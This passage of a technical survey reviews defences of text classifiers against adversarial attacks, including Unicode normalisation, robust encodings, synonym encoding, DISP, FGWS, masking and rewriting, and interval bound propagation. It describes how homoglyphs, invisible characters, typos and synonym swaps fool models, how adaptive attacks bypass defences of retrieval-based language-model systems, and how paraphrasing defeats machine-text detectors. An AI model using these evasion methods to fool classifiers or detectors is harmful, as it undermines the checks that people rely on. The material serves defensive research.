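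The training set contained attacked copies of many texts. Normalisation turned these copies back into duplicates of the originals, which the team's software then discarded, leaving only 1,223 distinct texts in a sample of 1,892 rows. A detector trained on such data was therefore trained without examples of these attacks. Without a normaliser at test time, it caught 11.05% of the texts with homoglyphs and 1.12% of those with zero-width spaces. Mady and colleagues therefore recommend training on raw text and normalising only the texts that the finished detector receives. With a normaliser at test time, the choice of training data matters much less. Detection averaged over all attacks was then 96.57% after training on raw text and 94.52% after training on normalised text, and each figure comes from a single training run.

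The normaliser had almost no effect on the other attacks, and on two English collections without Unicode tricks it left the results unchanged to four decimal places. It may do more harm in other languages. Deleting accents turns the German "schön" (beautiful) into "schon" (already), and a table that replaces Cyrillic letters would damage Russian text. Mady and colleagues tested only English and left other scripts as an open question.

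### Characters that the rules do not cover

This defence depends on whether its rules cover the characters that an attacker chooses. Khan and P tested this with a *sanitiser*, a pre-processor that removes or replaces suspicious material. They wrote it using only some of their attacks and recorded a digital fingerprint of its code before they had any results on the rest. Its character rules deleted zero-width spaces and replaced Cyrillic look-alikes inside Latin words. They then tested it on twelve Unicode tricks that they had not used to design it, including soft hyphens, full-width letters, combining accents and Greek look-alikes. These tricks turned 34.9% of the fine-tuned model's right answers into wrong ones without the sanitiser, and 23.7% with it.

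A second sanitiser deleted whole categories of characters: all format and control characters, all variation selectors (invisible characters that choose between styles of a symbol), and accents after Latin letters. It also converted full-width letters and replaced Greek as well as Cyrillic look-alikes. The loss fell to 1.5%, with no measurable change in accuracy on clean text. However, Khan and P wrote this version with the full list of attack families in mind, and they present its result as the best such rules could achieve, not as a fair test against unknown attacks. Deleting a whole Unicode category still covers characters the designer never thought of.

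Training on corrupted text helped much less. When Khan and P fine-tuned Laya on texts with typos, Cyrillic look-alikes and zero-width spaces, the loss from the twelve other tricks fell by only 3.7 points, from about 35%. Adversarial training may work better against other character edits, as the 2024 study of character attacks argues, but a few fixed rules did far more against invisible characters.

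### Scrambled letters

A misspelling changes the visible word, so there is no table of equivalent characters to consult. Jones and colleagues, whose attack cut the typo corrector's accuracy to 35.3%, designed *robust encodings* (RobEn) to defend against misspellings. In the simplest version, the attacker may rearrange the inner letters of every word but must leave the first and last letters in place.

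The encoder can ignore the order of the inner letters, as the word recogniser's input does, and list them alphabetically. "Miserable" and every permitted scramble of it become m-abeilrs-e, so the attacker cannot change the encoding. On the six sentence-classification tasks that Jones and colleagues also used for the corrector, BERT with this kind of encoding averaged 81.4% accuracy both on clean text and in the worst case. Without the encoding, BERT averaged 86.2% on clean text and 15.7% under a beam search. The encoding lowered accuracy on clean text by 4.8 points. It merges some distinct words, such as "form" and "from".

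Scrambling is easy to handle because it sorts words into separate groups. If one string is a scramble of a second, and the second is a scramble of a third, then the first is also a scramble of the third, a property that ordinary typos lack.

### Words that share a typo

The main experiments used the same attack rules as the test of the typo corrector, with one typo in every word and the first and last letters fixed. Under these rules, inserting a letter can turn "at" into "aet", and deleting one can turn "abet" into "aet". An encoder given "aet" cannot determine which word the writer meant. If "at" and "abet" have different encodings, "aet" can match only one of them, so the attacker can use "aet" to change the encoding of the other word.

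The obvious solution is to give "at" and "abet" the same encoding. "About" must then share it too, because "abet" and "about" can both become "abot", even though "at" and "about" have no typo in common. Jones and colleagues call the result of following all such links *connected component* encodings, after the term for a set of points in a network that are joined by paths. They linked words that share a typo among the 100,000 most frequent words in a large collection of American English, and gave each connected group a single encoding.

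These groups protect every word in the vocabulary, but they merge many words that an attacker could not have confused directly. To balance the two effects, RobEn measures each of them. Let $\pi(w)$ be the encoding of a single word, $B(w)$ the set of its permitted versions, including $w$ itself, and

$$B_\pi(w)=\{\pi(\tilde w):\tilde w\in B(w)\}$$

the set of encodings that an attacker can produce from it. *Stability* is high when these sets are small, especially for common words. For a grouping $C$ of $N$ words with relative frequencies $\rho(w_i)$,

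$$\mathrm{Stab}(C)=-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\rho(w_i)\,|B_\pi(w_i)|,$$

where the bars count the members of a set. The best possible value is $-1$, when every word has a single encoding.

RobEn also uses word frequencies to handle a typo that two groups share, giving it the encoding of the most frequent word it could have come from. It therefore treats "aet" as "at", which keeps the common word stable but leaves the rare word "abet" vulnerable. A string that is not a typo of any vocabulary word gets a general "unknown" encoding.

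*Fidelity* measures how well the encoding keeps different words apart. Each word $w_i$ has a vector $\vec v_i$ with a one in its own position and zeros elsewhere. The vector for a group $C_j$ is the average over its members, weighted by frequency:

$$\vec\mu_j=\frac{1}{R_j}\sum_{i:\,c(i)=j}\rho(w_i)\,\vec v_i,$$

where $c(i)$ is the number of the group that contains word $i$, and $R_j$ is the total frequency of the words in group $j$. Fidelity is then the negative of the average squared distance between a word and its group:

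$$\mathrm{Fid}(C)=-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\rho(w_i)\,\lVert\vec v_i-\vec\mu_{c(i)}\rVert^2.$$

The weighting reflects what happens in training. If "at" and "abet" share an encoding, nearly all the examples with that encoding contain "at", so the classifier learns to treat it as "at". This hardly affects sentences with "at", but makes the classifier less accurate on the few with "abet". Merging a rare word with a common one therefore reduces fidelity only slightly, while merging two common words reduces it a lot.

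RobEn looks for the grouping with the highest value of

$$\Phi(C)=\gamma\,\mathrm{Fid}(C)+(1-\gamma)\,\mathrm{Stab}(C),$$

where $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight on fidelity. Jones and colleagues used $\gamma=0.3$, which gave the best robust accuracy on a separate set of film reviews.

A vocabulary of three words shows how the formula works. Suppose "at" makes up 60% of the text, "about" 39% and "abet" 1%.

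| Grouping | Stability | Fidelity | $\Phi$ with $\gamma=0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "at", "about" and "abet" together | −1.00 | −0.488 | −0.846 |
| "at" alone, "about" with "abet" | −1.01 | −0.020 | −0.713 |
| All three separate | −1.02 | 0 | −0.714 |

If "abet", "at" and "about" are encoded separately, an attacker can give "abet" its own encoding, that of "at" (through the misspelling "aet") or that of "about" (through "abot"). Grouping "abet" with "about" removes one of these three options and loses very little fidelity. Adding "at" to the group would leave only one encoding, but the classifier could then no longer distinguish the common words "at" and "about".

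Trying every grouping of 100,000 words is impossible, so RobEn uses *agglomerative clustering*. It starts with each word in its own group. At each step, it considers pairs of groups that contain words with a shared typo and merges the pair that raises $\Phi$ the most. It stops when no merger would raise $\Phi$. In the example, it stops after joining "about" and "abet".

### Calculating robust accuracy exactly

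Agglomerative groups no longer guarantee one encoding per text, but they usually keep the number small. RobEn encodes each word independently, so the encodings that an attacker can produce from a text are all the combinations of the encodings of its words:

$$\{\alpha(\tilde x):\tilde x\in B(x)\}=B_\pi(x_1)\times\dots\times B_\pi(x_L).$$

The sentence "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 permitted versions. If the typos of "was" mapped to three encodings and those of each other word mapped to only one, three encoded texts would cover every version. Running the classifier on all three would then show whether it answers correctly for every version.

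Jones and colleagues did this for every test example with at most 10,000 encodings. Only 0.009% of the examples had more, and these were counted as errors. Most examples had very few. With agglomerative groups, 66% of the film reviews in SST-2 and 25% of the examples in RTE had a single encoding. Apart from the few examples over the limit, the result is the exact robust accuracy, whereas most other defences give only an upper or a lower bound.

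| Task | Connected components, clean (%) | Connected components, robust (%) | Agglomerative, clean (%) | Agglomerative, robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 80.6 | 80.1 | 83.1 | 80.7 |
| MRPC | 79.9 | 79.4 | 83.8 | 80.9 |
| QQP | 84.2 | 82.2 | 85.0 | 81.4 |
| MNLI | 65.7 | 61.4 | 69.1 | 62.8 |
| QNLI | 73.3 | 70.5 | 76.6 | 71.9 |
| RTE | 52.7 | 46.6 | 59.2 | 49.8 |
| Average | 72.7 | 70.0 | 76.1 | 71.3 |

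With agglomerative groups, BERT's robust accuracy averaged 71.3%, even when the attacker could put a typo in every word. On clean text it averaged 76.1%, about ten points less than BERT without an encoder and two points less than BERT with the typo corrector. Merging words therefore causes most of the total loss, and attacks add less than five points. The loss on clean text is about four points on MRPC but more than 15 on MNLI. On RTE, which has two possible answers, robust accuracy was 49.8%, no better than guessing.

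The connected components make the same trade-off in the opposite direction. On film reviews, their robust accuracy is only half a point below their clean accuracy. This gap arises because typos of words outside the vocabulary can coincide with typos of known words. Yet their robust accuracy is lower than that of the agglomerative groups on five of the six tasks, because their lower clean accuracy outweighs their smaller drop under attack. As $\gamma$ rises from zero, robust accuracy on film reviews first improves and then declines.

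Knowing the exact worst-case accuracy also makes it possible to measure how many successful attacks a search misses. Against the agglomerative groups, the beam search that Jones and colleagues had used on the corrector left accuracy at 73.4%, so it missed successful attacks on about 2% of the examples. The enumeration also showed that typos in four words per text were enough to lower accuracy as far as typos in every word did.

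The same groups served all six tasks because they depend on word frequencies and typos, not on labels. A new task needs only ordinary training on encoded text. RobEn represents each group by its most frequent word, so the encoded text still consists of English words that BERT knows, and BERT could use it directly.

The guarantee covers only typos that the rules allow. Charmer, a 2024 attack that ignored those rules, defeated both these encodings and the corrector. A designer could expand the perturbation set to include edits to the first and last letters, then build new groups. But more words would then share typos, so either the groups would have to grow or more words would have several encodings. RobEn also ignores context, which could in principle help to separate words such as "at" and "abet". Jones and colleagues leave open how an encoder could use neighbouring words without letting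 typos in those words change its output.

### Synonyms

The same idea can be applied to synonym substitution. If words with similar meanings share one encoding, swapping them has no effect. Chains cause more trouble here, because each substitution can look reasonable even when the first and last words are opposites. For example, "good" is close to "decent", "decent" might be close to "mediocre", and "mediocre" to "bad".

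Jia and colleagues examined the effect of merging all such chains. They linked each word in a 50,000-word vocabulary to its neighbours in the vector space that supplied their attacker's substitutes, which is designed to keep words with opposite meanings apart. One group still contained 19,122 words (38%), including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Another 24,389 words (49%) had no neighbours, so merging would leave them unchanged. Only the remaining 13% would form useful small groups. A sentiment classifier could hardly work with such an encoding, so they rejected it and trained their networks on an upper bound instead.

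Wang, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*, avoid the giant group by breaking the chains. Their *Synonym Encoding Method* uses the same kind of vector space and treats up to ten of a word's nearest neighbours within a distance of 0.5 as its synonyms. The program goes through the vocabulary from the most frequent word to the least frequent. If a word has no code yet, it gets the code of its closest synonym that has one. If none of its synonyms has a code, the word becomes its own code. The program then gives this code to all the word's synonyms that don't have one yet.

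Suppose the only links are those in the chain from "good" to "bad", and the words in order of frequency are "good", "bad", "decent" and "mediocre". The program starts with "good", makes it its own code and assigns that code to "decent" too. The only synonym of "bad" is "mediocre", which has no code yet, so the program makes "bad" its own code and assigns that code to "mediocre". It then skips "decent" and "mediocre" because both have codes. Before a review reaches the classifier, "decent" is replaced with "good" and "mediocre" with "bad", so the opposites remain in separate groups of two words each.

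The cut leaves a gap, though. "Decent" and "mediocre" are neighbours, so an attacker may swap them, and the swap changes the classifier's input from "good" to "bad". No choice of codes can avoid this. If every word had the same code as each of its neighbours, the codes would match along the whole chain, and "good" and "bad" would have the same one. An encoder that separates them must therefore give different codes to at least one pair of neighbours on every chain between them. By Jia and colleagues' count, such chains connect more than a third of the vocabulary. (Wang and colleagues define neighbours slightly differently, so the exact number would not carry over.)

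RobEn has the same problem with typos and manages it by leaving rare words vulnerable instead of common ones. This helps less with synonyms, because an attacker on a sentiment classifier targets words such as "decent" and "mediocre", which are fairly common and often decide the label. The attacker can also choose which word to swap, so an encoding that is stable for most words in a review still fails if the label depends on one word at the edge of a group.

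Wang and colleagues tested their method on film reviews (IMDB), news items sorted into four topics (AG's News) and questions sorted into ten (Yahoo! Answers). The classifiers were convolutional and recurrent networks and BERT. For each combination, they took 200 texts that the classifier had labelled correctly and ran three synonym attacks: a genetic search, a greedy search, and a greedy search that accounts for each word's importance. The attacks ran against the complete system, including the encoder.

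Wang and colleagues report that the encoder defended effectively against all three attacks. Accuracy on clean text was almost the same as without the encoder, and higher than with the interval-based training of Jia and colleagues. The encoder also blocked *transferred* attacks, in which an attacker alters a text to fool one classifier and then submits it to another. It required no extra training data or changes to the network, and it worked with BERT, for which Wang and colleagues considered interval bounds impractical at the time.

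These results measure accuracy under attack, so they set only an upper limit on robust accuracy. They also depend on where the attacker gets the substitutes. Wang and colleagues built the synonym lists for every method in the comparison from the same adjusted word vectors, which suits an encoder that groups words by distance in that space. An attacker who took substitutes from a dictionary or a language model would find more pairs with different codes. Ge, Hu and Zhao's *Towards Trustworthy NLP* groups synonym encoding with spelling correction among defences that try to detect or undo an attack, and places methods with provable guarantees in a separate category.

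RobEn's exact calculation would in principle work here too, and Jones and colleagues say that their framework extends easily to synonyms. A fixed synonym code also treats each word independently, so a program could list the codes an attacker can reach at each position and check every combination. This is practical for a short sentence with two or three vulnerable words. But a long film review might contain thirty words that each have a neighbour with a different code, and these alone would give $2^{30}$, or about a billion, encoded texts to check.

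## Detecting, masking and rewriting suspicious text

An encoder needs a list of the misspellings or synonyms to merge, and an attacker can use edits not on the list. Other pre-processors avoid this by looking for words that seem out of place, or by rewriting every text. They choose the new wording with a language model or word statistics. They can handle a wider range of edits, but most have too many possible outputs to check, so the evidence for them is mainly their accuracy under particular attacks.

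### Flagging altered words and estimating replacements

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Discriminate Perturbations for Blocking Adversarial Attacks in Text Classification*, built a pre-processor called DISP. It takes in a text that may contain edits and gives out the same text with the suspicious tokens replaced. The classifier needs no retraining. DISP works in three steps:

1. A copy of BERT, the *discriminator*, labels each token as altered or unaltered, based on its context.
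2. For each flagged token, a second copy of BERT receives the two tokens on either side, with a blank in the middle. It estimates the word vector of the missing word.
3. A search finds the word whose vector is closest to this estimate and puts it into the text.

DISP estimates a vector because the replacement only has to be close in meaning to the lost word. In a review that called a director "a very orignal artist", it replaced the misspelling with "imaginative", and BERT labelled the review correctly. The discriminator learned from texts in which a program had made random character and word edits.

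In the tests, Zhou and colleagues inserted, deleted or swapped characters, or replaced a word with a random one or with one of its ten nearest neighbours in a vector space. For each film review and kind of edit, they made 50 altered versions and kept one that changed the model's prediction or, if none did, the one that left the model least confident. This search was weak and did not target the pipeline with DISP in place.

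| Defence | SST-2, clean (%) | SST-2, attacked (%) | IMDB, clean (%) | IMDB, attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 63.5 | 94.3 | 85.7 |
| Spelling corrector | 91.7 | 78.2 | 91.9 | 87.8 |
| DISP | 92.3 | 80.8 | 93.8 | 93.1 |
| Spelling corrector, then DISP | 92.0 | 85.0 | 94.0 | 90.9 |

On clean reviews, DISP did not lower accuracy on SST-2 and lowered it by half a point on IMDB. Adding a spelling corrector helped on SST-2 but not on the longer IMDB reviews, where fewer than 3% of the words the corrector changed had been attacked.

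The discriminator was much better at finding misspellings than substituted words. On SST-2 it found 77% of all altered tokens, but only 55% of those replaced with a near neighbour, and about half of the tokens it flagged in that test were unaltered. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the flagged tokens with the true originals, accuracy on SST-2 rose from 80.8% to 84.3%. Wrong replacements therefore lowered accuracy by 3.5 points, and missed edits account for most of the remaining eight-point gap to clean accuracy.

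The IMDB results are harder to explain, because DISP restored almost all of the lost accuracy while finding only 42% of the altered tokens and 21% of the near-neighbour swaps. In many reviews it must have corrected the prediction without undoing the edit. This may be because the attack often produced texts that only just fooled BERT, so changing some other word was enough to reverse the error. An attacker who searched with DISP in place could look for texts that stay misclassified after the replacements, so the 93.1% is weak evidence of how well DISP would work against such an attacker.

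DISP also depends on the surrounding words to recover the missing one. When "disappointment" was misspelled in "My reaction in a word: disappointment", DISP replaced it with "that". This removed the only word that expressed an opinion, and BERT rated the review positive.

Zhou and colleagues give no running times in seconds. They used an index so that the time for each nearest-word search grows logarithmically with vocabulary size rather than linearly. Most of the added running time probably comes from BERT, which processes the whole text once more and then a five-token window for each flagged token.

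### Replacing rare words with common ones

Synonym attacks leave a statistical trace that is simpler to detect. In *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020) found that the substitutes are usually rarer than the words they replace. They ran the genetic attack on IMDB reviews against RoBERTa, a 2019 successor to BERT. The average log frequency in the training data was 6.5 for the replaced words and 3.7 for their substitutes, equivalent to a drop from about 665 occurrences to about 40.

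Their method, *frequency-guided word substitution* (FGWS), reverses this. Let $\phi(w)$ be the natural logarithm of the number of times word $w$ occurs in the training data. A word $x$ counts as rare if $\phi(x)$ is below a threshold $\delta$. For each rare word, FGWS collects a set $N(x)$ of dictionary synonyms and near neighbours in a vector space, and picks the most frequent:

$$x'=\underset{w\in N(x)}{\arg\max}\ \phi(w).$$

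It replaces $x$ with $x'$ if $x'$ is the more frequent of the two. This turns the submitted text $X$ into a new text $X'$. The classifier then processes both. If $y$ is its label for $X$, and $f_y$ is the probability it gives that label, FGWS flags the text as an attack when

$$f_y(X)-f_y(X')>\gamma.$$

FGWS therefore produces both a warning and a repaired text. Mozes and colleagues set the threshold $\gamma$ so that at most 10% of unaltered texts in a separate validation set triggered the warning.

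In one example, RoBERTa rated the review "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" positive with 99.9% confidence. The attack replaced "smart" with "impertinent" and "sweet" with "odoriferous", and RoBERTa rated the result negative with 56.3% confidence. Both substitutes are rare, so FGWS replaced them with their most frequent related words, which were "smart" and "sweet". This restored the original review, and the probability of a negative label fell from 56.3% to 0.1%. That drop of about 56 points would trigger the warning if the threshold were, say, 20 points. On the same text, DISP replaced "impertinent" with "little" and left "odoriferous" in place. RoBERTa then rated the review positive, but with only 79.3% confidence.

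FGWS also did better on average. The attacks in this comparison were the genetic search and PWWS, a greedy search that ranks words by their importance to the label.

| Reviews | Attack | No defence (%) | DISP (%) | FGWS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Genetic | 47.7 | 74.1 | 80.6 |
| IMDB | PWWS | 41.0 | 68.7 | 75.4 |
| SST-2 | Genetic | 40.8 | 60.1 | 61.7 |
| SST-2 | PWWS | 57.4 | 71.0 | 78.2 |

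DISP restored far less accuracy on IMDB here than in the tests by Zhou and colleagues. The classifiers differed, and the attacks here used a directed search, which is much stronger than the 50 random tries in those tests. The attacks here also targeted the classifier without the defence.

Replacing rare words lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on clean text by 0.2 points on IMDB and 1.8 on SST-2. On IMDB, FGWS flagged 81.5% of the successful genetic attacks but also 9.3% of unaltered reviews. If 100 of 10,000 incoming reviews were successful attacks, it would flag about 82 of them and about 920 unaltered reviews, so only one warning in twelve would be correct. A stricter threshold reduces the false alarms but misses more attacks.

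Some false alarms occur because a word's neighbours in a vector space are not always synonyms. In one review, FGWS replaced "wholeheartedly" in "i wholeheartedly recommend this dvd" with "disagree". This and several other replacements changed RoBERTa's label from positive to negative.

The method's main weakness is that it leaves common words alone, so if an attacker swaps one common word for another, the swap stays in the text. In a negative review that complained of "the same old killings", the attack changed "old" to "ancient". RoBERTa then rated the review positive, and FGWS changed nothing because "ancient" was too common. FGWS gives a rare word the same replacement in every context, so its repair step resembles synonym encoding in which every common word is its own code.

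In preliminary experiments, Mozes and colleagues restricted the attacks to substitutes as frequent as the original word. This made the attacks much weaker, because fewer words were available. FGWS therefore limits the edits open to an attacker who knows about it, but they left open how accurate it would be under such an attack. They also give no running times, though FGWS should need the least computation of these methods, since it requires only table look-ups and a second run of the classifier.

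FGWS is also the narrowest of these defences. Ge and colleagues tested it on texts from TextBugger, an attack that mixes misspellings with word substitutions. These texts had lowered BERT's accuracy on SST reviews from 90.1% to 28.1%, and FGWS raised it to only 39.1%. Pruthi and colleagues' word recogniser, which corrects misspellings, raised it to 76.8%. Against the genetic attack, FGWS did better than the recogniser, with accuracy of 74.0% compared with 41.9%.

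### Masking words and filling the gaps

To cover both kinds of edit, Ge and colleagues built a pre-processor called UMPS around *perplexity*, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of $k$ tokens $t_1,\dots,t_k$ it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln P(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\Big).$$

A perplexity of 50 means that the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. TextBugger's edits raised the average perplexity of SST reviews from 324 to 1,087 when the target was BERT.

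UMPS first masks every word that is not in its vocabulary. A language model generates eight candidate words for each gap, and UMPS picks the one closest in spelling to the original. In one review, this changed "flim" to "film". UMPS then finds the 10% of tokens that most influence the classifier's answer and replaces each with the dictionary synonym that gives the lowest perplexity. In the same review, this step replaced "creative" with "innovative", which was harmless but unnecessary.

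UMPS raised BERT's accuracy on attacked SST reviews to between 80% and 83% for all three attacks tested, and lowered accuracy on clean reviews by only half a point. However, Ge and colleagues measured how well it repaired texts that had already fooled the undefended classifier. UMPS is also slower than they suggest when they describe it as free of complex computation. By default, it runs 100 gradient calculations per text to find the influential tokens, and the language model must also score a new version of the text for every candidate synonym.

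Instead of deciding which words look suspicious, a pre-processor can mask words at random. Li, Song and Qiu (2022), in *Text Adversarial Purification as Defense against Adversarial Attacks*, adapted this idea from image classifiers, where a defender adds random noise to a picture and has a generative model remove it along with the attacker's changes. This is known as *purification*. For text, their system makes ten copies of the input, masks random words in each and also inserts masks at random places between words. BERT fills in all the masks. The classifier then processes the ten refilled texts $\hat X_1,\dots,\hat X_{10}$, and the system returns the average of their label probabilities:

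$$\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} f(\hat X_i).$$

In the main version, a single BERT model does both the filling and the classifying. Li and colleagues trained it on both tasks together, adding small adversarial changes to the word vectors.

Their tests gave the attacker the confidence scores of the complete system, unlike the tests of DISP, FGWS and UMPS. They used two attacks that replace the most important words first: TextFooler, which takes its substitutes from a synonym space, and BERT-Attack, which takes them from a language model.

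| Texts | Attack | Candidates per word | BERT (%) | With purification (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | None | – | 94.1 | 93.0 |
| IMDB | TextFooler | 12 | 20.4 | 81.5 |
| IMDB | TextFooler | 50 | 2.8 | 51.0 |
| IMDB | BERT-Attack | 12 | 18.5 | 76.7 |
| IMDB | BERT-Attack | 48 | 3.2 | 44.5 |
| AG's News | None | – | 92.0 | 90.6 |
| AG's News | TextFooler | 12 | 32.8 | 61.5 |
| AG's News | TextFooler | 50 | 19.4 | 34.9 |
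| AG's News | BERT-Attack | 12 | 34.3 | 49.7 |
| AG's News | BERT-Attack | 48 | 14.1 | 22.5 |

The defence lowered accuracy on clean text by between 1 and 1.5 points, and it raised accuracy under attack considerably when the attacker had only twelve candidates for each word. With about fifty candidates, accuracy on film reviews fell to around 50%, no better than guessing. On news items with four possible topics, it fell to 22.5% under BERT-Attack, slightly below guessing. Li and colleagues point out that long candidate lists damage the meaning of a text, so some of these altered texts may no longer have a clear label. The news items are also much shorter than the reviews, with an average of 40 words against 220, which leaves BERT less context for filling a gap.

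Masking and refilling did not usually recover the original text. In one example, a few changes had not been enough to fool the system, so the attacker had turned a review into "I know the wonderful general sense to knows that oils can not last endless". Many of these odd words remained after refilling, but the system still gave the correct label with about 80% confidence.

In a smaller test on 100 IMDB reviews, plain BERT had 10% accuracy under TextFooler with twelve candidates. Masking and refilling ten copies raised this to 72% without any special training and to 86% with the joint and adversarial training. With only one refilled copy, accuracy was 20% without the training and 63% with it. Much of the protection therefore came from training the classifier and averaging over copies.

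Random masking also hinders the attacker's search. TextFooler and BERT-Attack compare the classifier's confidence before and after a small change, and random refilling makes these comparisons noisy. Li and colleagues suggest that using more copies did not help further because averaging over them reduces the noise, which lets the attacker detect smaller differences. But this protection is weak, because an attacker who can submit the same text repeatedly can also average out the noise. The test targeted the complete system, but it used standard attacks that were not designed for a random defence, so the attacker was not fully adaptive.

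Li and colleagues give no running times, although they reduced some tests to 100 texts because attacking the defended system was slow. With ten copies of a text, BERT has to fill in and classify each one, so a request takes roughly twenty runs instead of one. Gietz and Kalita (2024) developed the random mask-and-refill design further in *MaskPure*. They report success against character edits as well as word substitutions, and combine the measured results with certified robustness.

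### Rewriting the whole text

A model can also learn to undo attacks directly. Gupta, Blum and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, trained T5, a language model that turns one text into another, to rewrite attacked texts into the originals. They ran TextFooler on a classifier's training data and saved the altered text after every substitution. If the attack needed $k$ substitutions, it produced a series of texts $\hat x_1,\dots,\hat x_k$, and the rewriter $T$ had to learn

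$$T(\hat x_i)=x\quad\text{for every } i,\qquad T(x)=x.$$

The intermediate texts matter because each substitution lowers the classifier's confidence, even before its answer changes. The last condition trains the rewriter to leave unaltered texts as they are.

Gupta and colleagues tested their rewriter, ATINTER, on two sets of film reviews, on news topics, and on sentence pairs where the classifier must judge whether one sentence implies the other. They attacked it with TextFooler and with four methods it had not been trained on, including one that changes characters. The attacks could make unlimited queries. On SST-2, one of the review sets, accuracy under attack was over four percentage points higher with ATINTER than with the best earlier defence. ATINTER lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews by 0.5%, while the earlier defence lowered it by 2.5%. The rewriter trained on SST-2 also improved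 robustness on news items by more than 10%, without retraining.

These percentages give the share of correctly classified texts on which an attack failed, not accuracy under attack, so errors on clean text do not count against a defence. One competing defence, which deletes random parts of the input, had the best score on the sentence pairs, although its clean accuracy there was close to chance. The attacks were standard ones, and none was designed to find wordings that a T5 rewriter reproduces or makes worse. T5 also adds delay because it must generate the whole text token by token before the classifier can start.

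Large language models can rewrite text without special training. In *Adversarial Text Purification*, Moraffah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2024) used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to rewrite texts that TextFooler had altered to fool BERT. With 50 candidates per word, they report 81.3% accuracy on AG's News after rewriting, against 34.9% for the masking method of Li and colleagues.

The prompt behind this result contained the correct label and asked for a sentence that the classifier would assign to it. A defender would not have that label, since finding it is the classifier's job. When the prompt asked only for a paraphrase, accuracy was 52.7%, which is a more realistic figure. Even this is not comparable with the 34.9% that Moraffah and colleagues copied from the earlier paper, because Li and colleagues had let the attacker search against the defended system, whereas GPT-3.5 only had to repair finished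 attacks on the undefended classifier. The clean accuracies that Moraffah and colleagues list are for the classifier without rewriting, so they do not show how much accuracy on clean text would fall if every text were paraphrased.

In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) attacked systems in which a language model acts on retrieved documents, a field related to text classification. They found that attacks adapted to the tested defences could reliably bypass them.

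### When rewriting removes the signal

Paraphrasing changes a text's wording, which is harmless if the label depends only on meaning and the paraphrase preserves that meaning. A text's topic is usually still clear after a good deal of damage, because an item about football usually contains many words about football. The defence that deletes random parts of the input therefore did well on news topics, but it ruined the classifier on the sentence pairs.

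For some labels, even a paraphrase that preserves the meaning perfectly removes the evidence a classifier needs. Detectors of machine-written text rely on habits of wording, such as a preference for words that a language model considers likely, and a paraphraser replaces those habits with its own. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) tested whether paraphrasing could nonetheless serve as a defence, reasoning that an attacker can craft a document but cannot control how it is paraphrased.

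They measured the result with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If a detector gives each text a score $S$, with higher scores for text that looks more machine-written, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen machine text $M$ scores higher than a randomly chosen human text $H$:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=P\big(S(M)>S(H)\big).$$

An AUROC of 1 means every machine text scores above every human one, and random scores would give 0.5. Unlike accuracy, AUROC does not depend on where the operator sets the threshold.

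Shill and Nandi took 100 human and 100 machine-written documents, along with versions of the machine documents that an attacker had already paraphrased. They generated five new paraphrases of each document and scored these instead of the original with Fast-DetectGPT, which measures how much a text's likelihood under a language model drops when a few words change. Paraphrasing before scoring lowered the detector's AUROC from 0.95 to 0.81 on unattacked documents. On the attacked documents, which the defence was supposed to help with, AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.77. A simpler detector based on the average likelihood of the words dropped from 0.86 to 0.63.

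Paraphrasing reduced the gap between the average scores of machine and human documents from 4.80 to 1.18. The machine average fell from 4.56 to −0.50, and the human average fell from −0.24 to −1.68. The average paraphrased machine document thus scored lower than the average original human document, so a detector that kept its old threshold would miss most of the machine-written text.

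## Computing an upper bound on the worst-case loss

Jia and colleagues calculate their upper bound on the worst-case loss with *interval bound propagation* (IBP), which needs neither a search for attacks nor a pre-processor. An ordinary run of a network takes one text and computes one value for each activation (a number inside the network). IBP covers every permitted version of the text in one calculation by computing a lower and an upper limit for each activation from the limits in the layer before. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) applied IBP to image classifiers, where the attacker may change every pixel slightly. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), IBP is at the core of all recent state-of-the-art methods for training networks that come with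 certificates.

Let $\underline z$ and $\overline z$ be the lower and upper limits of any number $z$ in the network. IBP is safe if, at every step, the true output lies inside the interval that the step produces whenever the true inputs lie inside their intervals. The true values then stay inside their intervals from the word vectors to the loss, so the upper limit on the loss is at least as high as the worst-case loss.

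### A box around the permitted words

The network represents each word $w$ by a vector $\phi(w)$. An attacker can put any word from the set $S(x,i)$ at position $i$, so Jia and colleagues take the lowest and highest value of each coordinate $j$ over that set:

$$\underline z_{ij}=\min_{w\in S(x,i)}\phi(w)_j,\qquad \overline z_{ij}=\max_{w\in S(x,i)}\phi(w)_j.$$

These limits describe the smallest box with sides parallel to the axes that contains the vectors of the original word and all its substitutes. The box is a rectangle when the vectors have two coordinates, and it has 300 dimensions when they have 300. This step is safe because every coordinate of a permitted word lies between the minimum and maximum for that coordinate.

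It also takes little compute, because each position gets its own box. For a text of twenty words with four substitutes each, the formula uses only 100 word vectors. Combinations of substitutes need no extra computation, because whichever words the attacker picks, every vector lies in the box for its position.

The boxes also contain points that are not the vector of any word, which no attacker can submit. The guarantee still holds, because a property that holds for every point in a set also holds for every point in its subsets. Huang and colleagues rely on the same principle but use a tighter shape, a simplex, because their attacker can make only a few edits and a box would allow edits to every symbol at once.

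### Rules for each kind of layer

A *linear layer* multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds up the results and adds a constant:

$$z=\sum_j a_jx_j+b.$$

Averaging word vectors is an operation of this kind. So is a convolution, which applies the same weights to each group of neighbouring words. The output is highest when every input with a positive weight is at its upper limit and every input with a negative weight is at its lower limit. It is lowest in the opposite case. Gowal and colleagues calculate both limits from the centre $\mu$ and the radius $r$ of the output's interval:

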